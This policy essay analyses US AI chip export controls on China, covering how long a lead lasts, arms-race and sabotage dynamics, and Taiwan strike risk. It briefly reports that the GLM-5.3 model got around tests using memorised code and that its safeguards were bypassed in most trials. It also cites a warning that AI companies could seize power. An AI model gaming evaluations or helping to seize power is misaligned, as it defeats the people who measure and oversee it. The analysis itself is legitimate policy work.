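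Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer. The company launched it in August but held back its weights for two weeks while security partners tested it, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports how often GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview produced complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine in Anthropic's tests. Baptista and Chen report Zhipu's own comparisons of GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* compares GLM-5.3 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using separate tests by the security firm Irregular.

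| Test | GLM-5.3 | American model | Who ran the test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 | Anthropic |
| Finding known vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% | Zhipu |
| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench score) | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% | Zhipu |
| Attack-development tasks finished in six hours | 130 | Mythos 5: 247 | Zhipu |
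| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 3 of 13 | GPT-6 Astra: 9 of 10, on a different set | Irregular |

Between four and five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched it, but by then American companies had better models. The close scores on CyberGym deserve some suspicion, because a model may remember published vulnerabilities from its training data. In another Irregular test, code reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80% of the successful GLM-5.3 runs that Irregular's researchers examined, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). Irregular has seen American models do the same.

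The US National Institute of Standards and Technology puts GLM-5.3 around four months behind the leading American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its longer estimate on Epoch AI's combined index of cyber tests. Both are well short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for.

A two-year lead could be worth far more than a four-month lead. According to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a model four months ahead can handle tasks 1.8 times as long as its rival can. With a 12-month lead, the tasks are about 6 times as long, and with a 24-month lead, about 34 times. Mythos Preview is evidence of what a few months were worth in 2026, so estimates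 based on it may be far too low for the lead that Anthropic has in mind.

The defenders' head start was also shorter in practice than the gap between models, because a repair protects people only once they install it, and attackers can use the published repair to find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users' browsers to build working one-click attacks on six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

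Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Communist Party would have had first access to it and could have used it against American infrastructure. Ding grants that this argument has some validity. Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might require laboratories to tell the government first, but it is unclear whom the rules cover, and Chinese researchers still contribute to public disclosures.

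Because Zhipu let anyone download GLM-5.3, criminals as well as the Chinese state could get the capability once the American lead ended. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get around the model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. As long as Chinese companies publish their best models, slowing them down also gives defenders everywhere more time.

The Mythos case supports the weak version of the argument. First access gave defenders a few months, during which they found thousands of flaws, but after that the advantage in that capability was nearly gone. The case is a poor test of the strong version, because the lead was short, AI research was not yet fully automated, and Anthropic used the time for defence. American companies stayed several months ahead by releasing better models, but nothing in the case suggests that the gap was growing by itself.

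### Whether a lead lasts once China has the chips

Amodei accepts that China will probably catch up in chips over 10 to 15 years. In the toy model, which is only a rough guide, two sides with equal compute go through the same stages at the same speed. If China reached equal compute while a year behind and could copy nothing, it would therefore stay a year behind.

The value of a one-year lead would depend on r, which measures how strongly software progress feeds on itself. At r = 1, a 12-month lead is worth 12 software doublings for as long as r stays at 1. At r = 0.7, it is worth about 7 doublings at the end of the leader's first year of automated research and little more than one after five years. At r = 0.4, it falls from about 4 doublings to less than half of one over the same period. The lead keeps its value only if r stays at 1 or above, and copying would shorten it in every case.

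Even if r is high, software cannot improve past its physical limits. Once both sides approach those limits, they have similar software, and the side with more chips can run more of it. A software lead would then matter much less than a larger chip industry. If the controls had helped China build that industry, they would have weakened the American position in the long run.

The strong version therefore requires the leader to turn its temporary advantage into something else, such as military superiority or settled alliances, before China has the chips. The American nuclear monopoly is a discouraging precedent. Between 1945 and 1949, the United States neither prevented Soviet control of eastern Europe nor stopped the Soviet Union from building its own bomb. Supporters can reply that nuclear weapons didn't help to design better nuclear weapons, whereas AI may improve itself, so the argument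 again depends on r.

### Whether one dominant power would be stable or welcome

Amodei's best case in 2025 was a unipolar world, though he was unsure that it would last. Theorists of international relations have argued about such worlds for decades. Kenneth Waltz, one of the most influential, thought unipolarity was the least durable arrangement, partly because other states tend to build up their own strength to counter a dominant power.

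American experience after the Cold War partly supports the doubters. The United States had no equal in the 1990s, yet it could not stop India and Pakistan from testing nuclear weapons in 1998. It later failed to win in Afghanistan despite its superior technology, because it was willing to commit only part of its strength. Most wars are limited in this way, so better technology often does not decide them.

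China would also be a much stronger opponent than any of those countries. Even two years behind, it would have nuclear weapons and AI systems as good as the best American ones from two years earlier. If those systems were already dangerous, the lead would not remove the danger. To keep its advantage, the United States might have to stop China from reaching the next level of AI capability, and if China refused to agree to that, the United States could only do it by coercion.

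The value of a lead also depends on who would hold the power. Segal notes that private companies have most of the capacity to develop new models and understand them better than regulators do. He warns that if those companies achieved superintelligence, they could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. The American government does not fully control these companies. Around the start of 2026, the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. It named the company a supply chain risk while American forces were using its Claude model in operations in Iran.

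These doubts apply mostly to the strong version, which would require people outside the United States, and many inside it, to trust whichever company or government held the lead for as long as it lasted. The weak version requires only enough time to repair systems, agree on rules or proceed more carefully, but a government that wants those benefits needs plans for them before the lead begins to shrink.

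## Whether controls provoke arming and racing

The fifth premise compares the value of a lead with the drawbacks of the controls. Critics think one drawback could cancel the benefit, because controls meant to gain time may instead push China into the race that the United States hopes to win, and so leave less time.

### How controls could start a race

Critics argue that the controls feed a cycle of escalation. In their account, American officials and companies justify the controls by saying that the first country to build AI far beyond human ability would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to impose its will on any rival. Chinese leaders conclude that Washington is seeking dominance, so they spend more on chips, retaliate against American industry and speed up their own AI programme. American officials take this as proof that China was racing all along and tighten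 the controls again.

Paul Triolo, the critic of the controls at the Asia Society, gives the fullest account of this loop in the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*. He calls the arms race a self-fulfilling prophecy. He thinks beliefs may matter more than capability, since either government could wrongly conclude that the other is about to win. He also quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo works for a consultancy that advises international businesses, some of which would gain from looser rules.

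In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the assumptions used to justify racing to superintelligence also give reasons not to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and states act to survive, then a state about to lose the race would have a strong reason to stop its rival, by force if necessary. Racing would also reward whoever took the most risks with safety, and victory would concentrate enormous power in a few hands. Katzke and Futerman call the situation a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint to a race, but each will race if it expects the other to.

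An example with invented payoffs shows how controls could affect the decision to race. Suppose each country values mutual restraint at 3, racing alone at 2, racing together at 1, and holding back while the other races at 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability p expects 3p from restraint and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back only if p is above one half. Controls that convince Beijing of American ambitions lower its p and make a Chinese race more likely. But controls also change the American payoffs, because a country with far more chips loses less by holding back while its rival races. If that outcome is worth 1 to Washington instead of 0, restraint is its better choice whenever p is above zero.

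In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues that there is little evidence of a Chinese state effort to reach superintelligence first, and that American talk of a race could bring one about. He and Stephen Cave warned in a 2018 paper that the language of a race can do harm even when nobody is racing, because it discourages dialogue and shared work on safety.

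### What China did after each round of controls

If the loop is real, new American controls should provoke Chinese responses that would not have happened otherwise. The dates support this for some of Beijing's measures but not all.

| American action | Chinese action that followed | Likely link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022: first chip and tool controls | Complaint to the World Trade Organization in December 2022 | Direct |
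| October 2023: tighter chip limits | Licensing of graphite exports, announced three days later | Probable, from the timing |
| December 2024: more controls on chips, memory and tools | Ban on sales of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States | Direct |
| April 2025: worldwide tariffs | Licensing of seven rare earths | Tariffs, not chips |
| September 2025: blacklist extended to subsidiaries of listed companies | Broader rare-earth restrictions in October | Probable, though the rule covered much more than chips |
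| November 2026: limits on rented compute | Threat of countermeasures, then a longer pause in the December 2024 ban | No retaliation by late November |

China's December 2024 ban on mineral exports to the United States is the clearest case of retaliation. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) describes it as a response to the Biden administration's widening chip curbs, and cites American government estimates that China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium. Chipmakers and weapons manufacturers need the banned minerals. China suspended the ban in November 2025 but still forbids sales to American military users.

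The rare-earth restrictions did more damage, and critics often blame the chip controls for them. Triolo's *Rethinking the “Small Yard, High Fence” Framework* describes the April 2025 licensing system as Beijing's answer to American controls on advanced computing. The timing suggests that Donald Trump's worldwide tariffs were a more immediate cause. China imposed the system two days after he announced them, and before Washington halted sales of the H20 chip later that month. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) also links the system to the tariffs.

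Triolo's stronger point is that Beijing had been preparing the system since 2022. The chip controls may have persuaded China to build the system, which it then used in a tariff dispute. They were not the only reason, since China passed its general export control law in 2020, after the United States began restricting Huawei. Triolo expects the new system to constrain American policy for a decade, partly because American missile guidance systems contain rare-earth magnets and replacing the Chinese supply will take years.

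The controls' effect on China's state chip fund is harder to judge. Beijing raised about 139 billion yuan for the fund in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in May 2024. The third round was roughly as large as the first two together, which fits the claim that the controls spurred investment. But the rounds came every five years, and they were already growing before the third, which was 69% larger than the second, while the second was 47% larger than the first. The controls may have made the third round bigger, but China would probably have raised one anyway.

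Purchasing rules also began before the chip controls. In September 2022, a month before the first controls, Beijing told state-owned companies in sensitive industries to replace foreign software by 2027, according to a Wall Street Journal report. The later rules for AI chips owe more to the controls. Reuters reported in November 2025 that officials had told new data centres with state funding to use only domestic AI chips. Such a requirement would have been very costly before the controls gave Huawei a large market and a reason to improve.

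American controls therefore made a state programme larger and more urgent, and probably caused some of the retaliation. After the November 2026 rule, Brian Wong of the University of Hong Kong said China aimed to wean itself off the United States within two to three years. He told The Business Times' *US chip curbs force Xi Jinping to weigh response before Trump summit* (2026) that the timeline "has accelerated but hasn't changed", an unclear phrase that may mean Beijing is hurrying towards a goal it already had.

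### Beijing's response to the November 2026 rule

The rule on rented compute was a good test of the loop because it threatened a large part of China's computing power and came three days before a summit. According to The Business Times, the two governments also had a tacit bargain in which Washington held off on new technology restrictions and China kept exporting minerals. The Commerce Department said the rule closed loopholes, but Beijing called it a breach of what the two leaders had agreed.

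China's foreign ministry accused Washington of economic coercion and of suppressing Chinese high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reported that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted. Neither ministry announced a specific step.

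Beijing could have retaliated by letting its suspension of the minerals ban expire on 27 November, which would have automatically restored the ban. Instead, on 24 November, the commerce ministry extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. A Chinese trade researcher quoted in Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) described the extension as continued goodwill.

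Chinese officials seem to have read the rule as the work of one faction in Washington. Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the investment bank Natixis, argues in NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* that newly exposed divisions within the administration gave Beijing a reason to protect its relationship with Trump. In Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, the academic Chen Hong similarly blamed domestic political pressure and struggles between departments. The loop depends on Beijing seeing a single American plan for dominance, but here its experts saw a disorganised government.

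Two weeks is a short test, though. The extension lasts only two months and expires at about the same time as the trade truce, which ends on 10 January, so China could still retaliate soon. On 25 November, Washington announced plans for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. If the truce collapses, it will be hard to tell how much the chip controls contributed.

Fear of retaliation also influences Washington. The Straits Times reports that China's mineral controls helped make the United States back down in the 2025 trade war. dpa-AFX's *Neue US-Einschränkungen für Export von KI-Chips* reports that in November 2026 Trump defended his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, against the charge of resisting tougher chip rules by saying that Lutnick had not wanted to damage relations with China. This is a problem for the argument about timing even if no race follows, because a government that fears losing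 rare earths may loosen the controls just before the critical window.

### Whether China is racing for the frontier

Several large Chinese companies want to build the most capable AI. DeepSeek has made artificial general intelligence its stated goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. By contrast, the Chinese state's "AI Plus" plan, from August 2025, sets targets for spreading AI through the economy, including use of AI devices and agents above 70% by 2027, but sets no date for reaching superintelligence.

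Beijing's treatment of the H200 is better evidence than any plan, because it meant giving up good chips. A government that expected the contest to be decided in two or three years would want every good chip it could get, but Chinese regulators held back hundreds of thousands of H200s. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes a "paucity of orders" for the H200 as China tries to build its own chips. That behaviour suits a country preparing for a long industrial competition.

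It could also mean that Beijing was holding out for better chips, or that it was counting on rented American compute abroad. Beijing could also change its mind quickly. If Chinese leaders became convinced in 2027 that American systems were improving themselves, they could concentrate their chips in one laboratory and buy whatever chips Washington would let them buy.

If China is not racing for the frontier, Americans have less reason to fear losing, and the urgency in Anthropic's scenarios looks overstated. It would also mean that four years of controls have not made China race, so the critics' strongest claim has not come true. Critics can still argue that the danger lies ahead, because few officials in either country took superintelligence seriously in 2022 and many do now. In 2025, Triolo thought Beijing knew of the American talk about decisive advantage but had probably not worked through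 what it implied.

American officials sometimes reason as the loop predicts. Bessent said after the summit that American laboratories must keep their technological lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The models and the threat are real, so he is not simply misreading the situation. But if Chinese laboratories built these models partly because the controls pushed them towards independence, each side would be reacting to something the other helped to cause.

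### How a wide or narrow lead affects caution

The weak version of the supporters' argument, that a lead gives the leader time to be careful, implies that widening the lead through controls would make the race safer even if it made the race more hostile.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this problem in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

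A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team wins safely, where e is the enmity between the teams. A team does not care who wins when e = 0, and finds a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team can overtake it only by accepting a safety level just below s − D. Overtaking gives the second team a payoff of almost s − D, while letting the leader win gives it (1 − e)s, where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than D/e. The leader chooses the highest safety level that does not make overtaking worthwhile, which is D/e, or 1 if D is at least as large as e.

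The following table uses that result to give the chance of disaster, 1 − s.

| Lead, D | Low enmity (e = 0.25) | Medium enmity (e = 0.5) | Maximum enmity (e = 1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.25 | 0% | 50% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 50% |

Within each column, a wider lead makes disaster less likely until the leader can be completely careful, which fits the supporters' claim. Within each row, more enmity makes disaster more likely at any lead too small to remove the risk, which fits the critics' claim. If controls raised the lead from 0.1 to 0.25 while enmity rose from low to medium, the chance of disaster would fall from 60% to 50%. If enmity instead rose to the maximum, the chance would increase to 75%. In this model, controls help only when they widen the lead by a larger proportion than they increase enmity.

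Nobody has measured either quantity for the United States and China. The measured lag of the best open-weight models widened only slightly in the year to late 2026, and Beijing's mild reaction to the November rule suggests that enmity did not rise sharply either. The rule had barely taken effect, so both observations are weak evidence about its eventual results.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information about the teams' positions makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows it is behind has more reason to take risks with safety than one that knows nothing about its position. Frequent public measurements of the gap between American and Chinese models could increase the danger in this way. Knowing how careful the other side is might well reduce it, but the model leaves this out.

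Jeffrey Ding doubts that a large American lead necessarily makes AI safer, and cites the same paper in ChinAI. The sentence he quotes is about adding teams to a race in which each knows only its own capability. Adding teams increases the danger when risk-taking decides the race, but not when skill does. That finding doesn't bear directly on the size of a lead, and when capabilities are public, a larger lead does make AI safer in the model. But the model assumes that a leader will use its whole advantage for safety because it gains nothing by winning by a wider margin. A company that earns money from being further ahead, or a government that wants military superiority, might use its advantage differently.

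### Whether Americans would use a lead to be careful

Amodei asked for an "extra year or two" in September 2026, but Chinese developers are four to eight months behind on most measures. The United States would therefore fall behind if it took that time alone, unless Chinese progress depends on copying American models.

His plan therefore depends on cooperation with China. Whether talks can coexist with controls is as important as the size of the lead.

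American companies also race each other. In the model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leader can be only as cautious as its lead over its nearest competitor allows, wherever that competitor is. Within weeks, OpenAI had a model comparable to Claude Mythos Preview in AISI's attack simulations. Chip controls do nothing to widen the gap between American companies. These companies may be less hostile to each other than to China, which would allow more caution at the same gap, but commercial rivalry can be fierce when tens of billions of dollars depend on it.

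A lead over China could still help by weakening the domestic objection that safety laws would let China overtake the US, but Congress or the president would have to act. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that at the summit in Shenzhen, Trump opposed anything that would "control or stifle" superintelligence, though he also thought it needed watching. It also reports that Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development. With opinion in Washington this divided, more time alone would not guarantee new rules.

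Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows that a company will sometimes use a head start for defence. But Anthropic delayed the general release of a finished model while it kept developing stronger ones. The caution Amodei describes would slow development itself, which is a much bigger sacrifice for a company and helps any competitor that does not also slow down. Mythos is therefore weak evidence that companies would use a lead to slow down unless a law required it.

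### Trading controls for an agreement

Controls can be useful in bargaining because China wants them lifted. Dexter Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told The Business Times that export controls upset Chinese leaders more than almost anything except perhaps Taiwan. If so, Washington could offer to relax them in return for limits on dangerous AI. It already trades controls for other things, as in the truce of late 2025, which paused the American rule on subsidiaries along with China's broader restrictions on rare earths.

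Such a trade would be difficult if a compute edge matters most during the first years of automated research, because Washington would be giving up chips when they were worth most. The offer would also be worth less to China, which is replacing American chips. Supporters of the controls would have to believe that an agreement protected them better than the edge did, which would depend on whether they could verify China's compliance.

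*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the British foreign policy institute Chatham House, criticises both the Biden and the Trump administrations for treating chips as a prize to restrict or bargain with, even though better algorithms and smuggling weaken any control on hardware. It also argues that Washington's changes of policy leave allies unable to plan. Inconsistency harms bargaining with China too, because Beijing has little reason to make concessions in return for one that the next rule might cancel. The institute recommends combining chip controls with limits on large training runs, rented access and use of the models. Most of the article is about whether controls work, not how to negotiate, so it is limited evidence against trading them.

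Bargaining from strength can fail, as it did in 1946. The United States, then the only country with nuclear weapons, proposed international control of atomic energy in the Baruch Plan, but it would have given up its own bombs only after an inspection system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and it tested its own bomb three years later. It feared that accepting the American plan would make its weakness permanent, and China could have the same fear about an AI agreement that froze an American lead.

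Ding thinks tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation on safety, although he allows that they might still be justified. He worries most about on-chip verification, meaning hardware that can report where a chip is or how it is being used. An agreement to limit training runs would be easier to check if both countries used such chips. But controls push China towards chips that Americans neither design nor inspect, and smugglers have reason to hide the American chips they deliver. On the other hand, even if China relied entirely on American hardware, it might never trust an American device to report on its laboratories.

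Talks have continued despite the dispute. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported on 24 September that the two countries had just held their first AI dialogue. Two days later, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the White House had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. In mid-November, Bloomberg still described the upcoming safety talks as the countries' first, so the earlier contact may have been less formal. The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reports that the disagreement over chips might affect the talks.

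Four days after the new rule, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the summit included this commitment, and in its account, China promised only greater cooperation on AI. The new rule did not stop the leaders from agreeing on something, but an unwritten promise about military decisions is far easier to make than a limit on training runs. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first treaties limiting nuclear arms while Western countries still restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc, which suggests that controls need not prevent an agreement if both governments want one badly enough.

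### Sabotage as a response short of war

A country that expects to lose the race can also try to slow the leader down. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that if one state bids for sole control of superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project, and that the fear of this should deter any state from trying. They call this standoff mutual assured AI malfunction.

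A rival could begin by spying on a project and then covertly interfere with it, for example by corrupting a training run. It could then launch open cyberattacks on data centres or the power supply, and finally attack the buildings physically. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want governments to make the threat stable by clarifying what would trigger each type of attack and building large data centres away from cities. They also want states to track advanced chips to keep them from terrorists and rogue governments.

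If they are right, a successful control policy could give China more reason to attack American projects as the United States pulls further ahead. A lead that lowers the risk of careless development in the race model would then raise the risk of sabotage. This objection applies more to the strong version of the argument for controls, under which the United States seeks the lasting advantage that sabotage is supposed to prevent. If the United States openly used its lead to test systems and negotiate, China would have less reason to interfere, but only if it believed that was how the lead was being used.

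Triolo, a critic of the controls, describes the same danger in his essay. He fears that uncertainty about who is close to superintelligence could lead either government to consider cyber or physical attacks on data centres, or lead Beijing to act against Taiwan.

Sabotage may also be a poor deterrent. To respond in time, China would have to know that an American company had begun fully automated research, but the change may be gradual and happen inside a few private laboratories. China would then have to do enough damage to matter. Corrupting one training run might delay the leader by only weeks, and copies of the software would survive in other data centres. If research were accelerating sharply, China could be too late if it waited for certainty, so it would have to act on weaker evidence. In a slow takeoff, it would have more time to check its suspicions and try diplomacy first.

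China's tools for sabotage are improving, however. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at attacking a browser within five months, and anyone can download it, so American laboratories already have to defend against such tools. Limiting China's compute would reduce the number of AI systems it could use for an attack, but stealing data or disrupting a power supply takes far fewer chips than training a leading model. Controls would also give China more reason to attack, and a country with a tenth of the compute could still do serious damage.

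## Whether controls make conflict over Taiwan more likely

China could also respond to a growing American lead by attacking the factories that supply the United States with chips. TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, most of them in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. A war there could draw in the United States, so even a small increase in the chance of war would be a strong reason against the controls.

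### Thompson's two claims

In 2020, after Washington barred Huawei from using TSMC, Ben Thompson of Stratechery, who has lived in Taipei on and off for more than twenty years, wrote that the United States and China's need for the company helped to keep the peace, and that cutting China off weakened this restraint. In *Chips and China*, published three weeks after the October 2022 controls began, he was more worried but still thought war unlikely because it would wreck both economies.

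In Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025), Thompson argued that China has a strong reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC's chips, but that the controls have pushed it to manage with SMIC's factories and Huawei's designs. The American AI industry still depends on TSMC almost completely. A war that destroyed TSMC's factories would therefore hurt China less than it once would have, and hurt the United States more.

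The International Center for Law & Economics describes two ways the controls reduce China's dependence on TSMC. Chinese companies that cannot buy TSMC's products lose nothing if a war stops production. The controls also encourage China to build its own advanced factories, and once it has them, lifting the controls may not make it dependent again.

Thompson also argues that an American monopoly on powerful AI would give China a reason to attack. He thinks China has held off partly because its advantages in manufacturing and military strength grow every year, which makes it prudent to wait. Waiting would stop being prudent if the United States were about to develop AI that mattered in war while China had no access to the chips. He used this argument against Amodei in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* in January 2026, after Amodei compared chip sales to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.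 Thompson wrote that AI, unlike nuclear weapons, depends on factories that Chinese missiles could easily destroy without an invasion. If only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, he argued, China's best strategy would become "taking TSMC off of the board".

Either claim could be true without the other. The monopoly claim would hold even if China had never bought a chip from TSMC, and the dependence claim would hold without powerful AI, since it would apply equally to chips for phones.

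Thompson wants the United States to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's best chips and to let Huawei and others have TSMC make the chips they design. He would also close the loopholes in the ban on chipmaking tools and subsidise American factories so that the United States needs Taiwan less. He admits that selling the chips would "unleash China in terms of AI" and says he finds parts of his own plan distasteful or dangerous. He agrees with most supporters of the controls about restricting tools, but his aim is to keep Chinese factories too weak to replace TSMC, so that China goes on needing Taiwan.

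### The decision to strike as an inequality

A preventive strike is an attack made now because the attacker expects to be in a worse position later. Suppose that Beijing is considering a missile attack on TSMC's factories. It fears a lockout, in which only the United States has AI that brings a lasting military advantage. Let p be the chance of a lockout if China waits, H the harm a lockout would do to China, W the cost of the war that would follow a strike, and D the loss to China from its own dependence on the factories. A strike looks better than waiting if

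p × H > W + D

The dependence claim is that controls lower D. The monopoly claim is that they raise p, and it assumes that H is very large.

The numbers in the following table are invented. They set the harm of a lockout at 100 and measure the other losses against it.

| Situation | p | Expected loss from waiting (p × H) | Cost of striking (W + D) | Does China strike? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
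| China buys from TSMC and no lockout looks near | 10% | 10 | 40 + 10 = 50 | No |
| Controls have reduced China's dependence | 10% | 10 | 40 + 2 = 42 | No |
| A lockout looks near, but China still depends on TSMC | 45% | 45 | 40 + 10 = 50 | No |
| A lockout looks near and China no longer depends on TSMC | 45% | 45 | 40 + 2 = 42 | Yes |

In this example, China strikes only if both of Thompson's claims are true. Lower dependence means that a 42% chance of a lockout is enough to justify a strike, down from 50%. That matters only to a government already close to striking, because the war costs far more than the lost chips. If the cost of war were 90, neither change would matter.

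The inequality also assumes that a strike would remove the danger completely. If q is the chance of a lockout even after the factories are gone, the condition becomes

(p − q) × H > W + D

In the last row of the table, the strike would have to cut the chance of a lockout from 45% to below 3% for China to gain more than it loses. If the strike cut the chance only to 25%, China would gain 20 and lose 42.

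These terms correspond closely to those in RAND's work on preventive war. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies a framework of variables to artificial general intelligence. Clark (2025), in his newsletter *Import AI 430*, quotes the list of variables from a later version of the study: the expected shift in the balance of power (p and H), how well the available forms of attack would work (the gap between p and q), what they would cost (W and D), and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable.

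The inequality above leaves out that last variable, which can matter a great deal. If Beijing thought there was an even chance of an equally damaging war over Taiwan without a first strike, it would expect to bear half of the 42 anyway. A strike would then need to cut the chance of a lockout by only 21 points.

### How much compute a strike would deny

A strike on TSMC would stop its production of new chips but would not affect the chips already running in data centres in Texas or Malaysia. The effect on the American compute advantage therefore depends on how many chips the United States has by then and how soon the contest is decided.

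By the estimates used earlier, the world outside China has about 41 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2026 and China has 3.7 million, a ratio of 11 to 1. Epoch AI expects nearly 100 million from Nvidia in 2028 and about one million from Huawei. For a rough calculation, assume that Nvidia ships 48 million in 2027, which is on a steady growth path between its 2026 and 2028 figures, and that Huawei makes about one million that year too. Assume also that nobody replaces TSMC's output before 2029, that Chinese factories keep working, and that the war ends China's access to the million or so H100 equivalents it rents abroad.

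| Date of strike | Compute outside China, end of 2028 (H100 equivalents) | Chinese compute, end of 2028 (H100 equivalents) | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No strike | 189 million | 5.7 million | 33 to 1 |
| Start of 2028 | 90 million | 4.7 million | 19 to 1 |
| Start of 2027 | 42 million | 4.7 million | 9 to 1 |

Even an immediate strike would leave the rest of the world with about nine times China's compute two years later, not far below today's ratio. In the toy model, China's automated research would then be 3 times slower than America's, compared with almost 6 times slower without a strike. American laboratories would have less than a quarter of the chips they would otherwise have had, and their research would run at about half the speed.

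A strike at the start of 2028 would deny much less, and one in the middle of that year less still. This weakens the monopoly claim, because China would have most reason to strike when an American breakthrough was close, and by then the Americans would already have most of the chips they needed for it.

The result changes if the takeoff is slow and needs ever more hardware. If training compute sets a ceiling on what better algorithms can achieve, losing TSMC would stop American progress at that ceiling, and China could then catch up. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030. At that rate China would pass an American stock still at 42 million in about 2032, if nobody had rebuilt the lost production by then and China's own factories had survived the war.

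Estimates of the time to rebuild vary widely. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, cites one report in which other companies need 20 months to catch up with TSMC, and a discussion in which world production of microprocessors falls to the level of the early 2000s for perhaps 15 years. The 20-month estimate looks optimistic. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, says that even TSMC needs two to three years to build a new factory, and that the $52 billion to $56 billion it planned to spend in 2026 would add almost nothing to output that year and little in 2027.

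The LessWrong essay leaves open which side would come out ahead in compute. China also relies on chips made in Taiwan, and the essay predicts that Washington would stop all chip sales to China and crack down on smuggling once a war began. If the United States bombed Chinese chip factories in return, or China disabled the American ones, production might end on both sides, and the larger American stock of chips would then matter more.

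The calculation leaves out damage to the rest of the economy. Taiwan also makes ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and much of the American economy would suffer without them. AI companies might lose the customers and investors that pay for their research, and the armed forces might take over some of their data centres. A strike could therefore slow American AI by more than the chip figures imply. China would suffer a similar economic shock, which belongs in W.

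### Arizona and the packaging problem

The United States can make a strike less useful by producing more chips at home. TSMC's first Arizona plant began making 4-nanometre chips in 2025, including some for Nvidia. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) reports that TSMC has committed more than $100 billion to further factories, a research centre and packaging plants in the United States.

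The weak point is packaging, the step in which another plant joins an AI chip's processor to its high-bandwidth memory in a single unit. As of January 2026, according to Thompson, TSMC still had to send its Arizona chips to Taiwan for packaging and testing. A strike on Taiwan that year would also have stopped the supply of finished chips from Arizona until someone could package them elsewhere.

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, of CSIS and Georgetown University, doubted that the United States would achieve meaningful independence from Taiwan for chips before 2030. They think Beijing might see this as a shrinking window of opportunity, because an attack would slow American AI most while the dependence lasted. Supporters of the controls expect automated AI research to begin during the years of greatest dependence.

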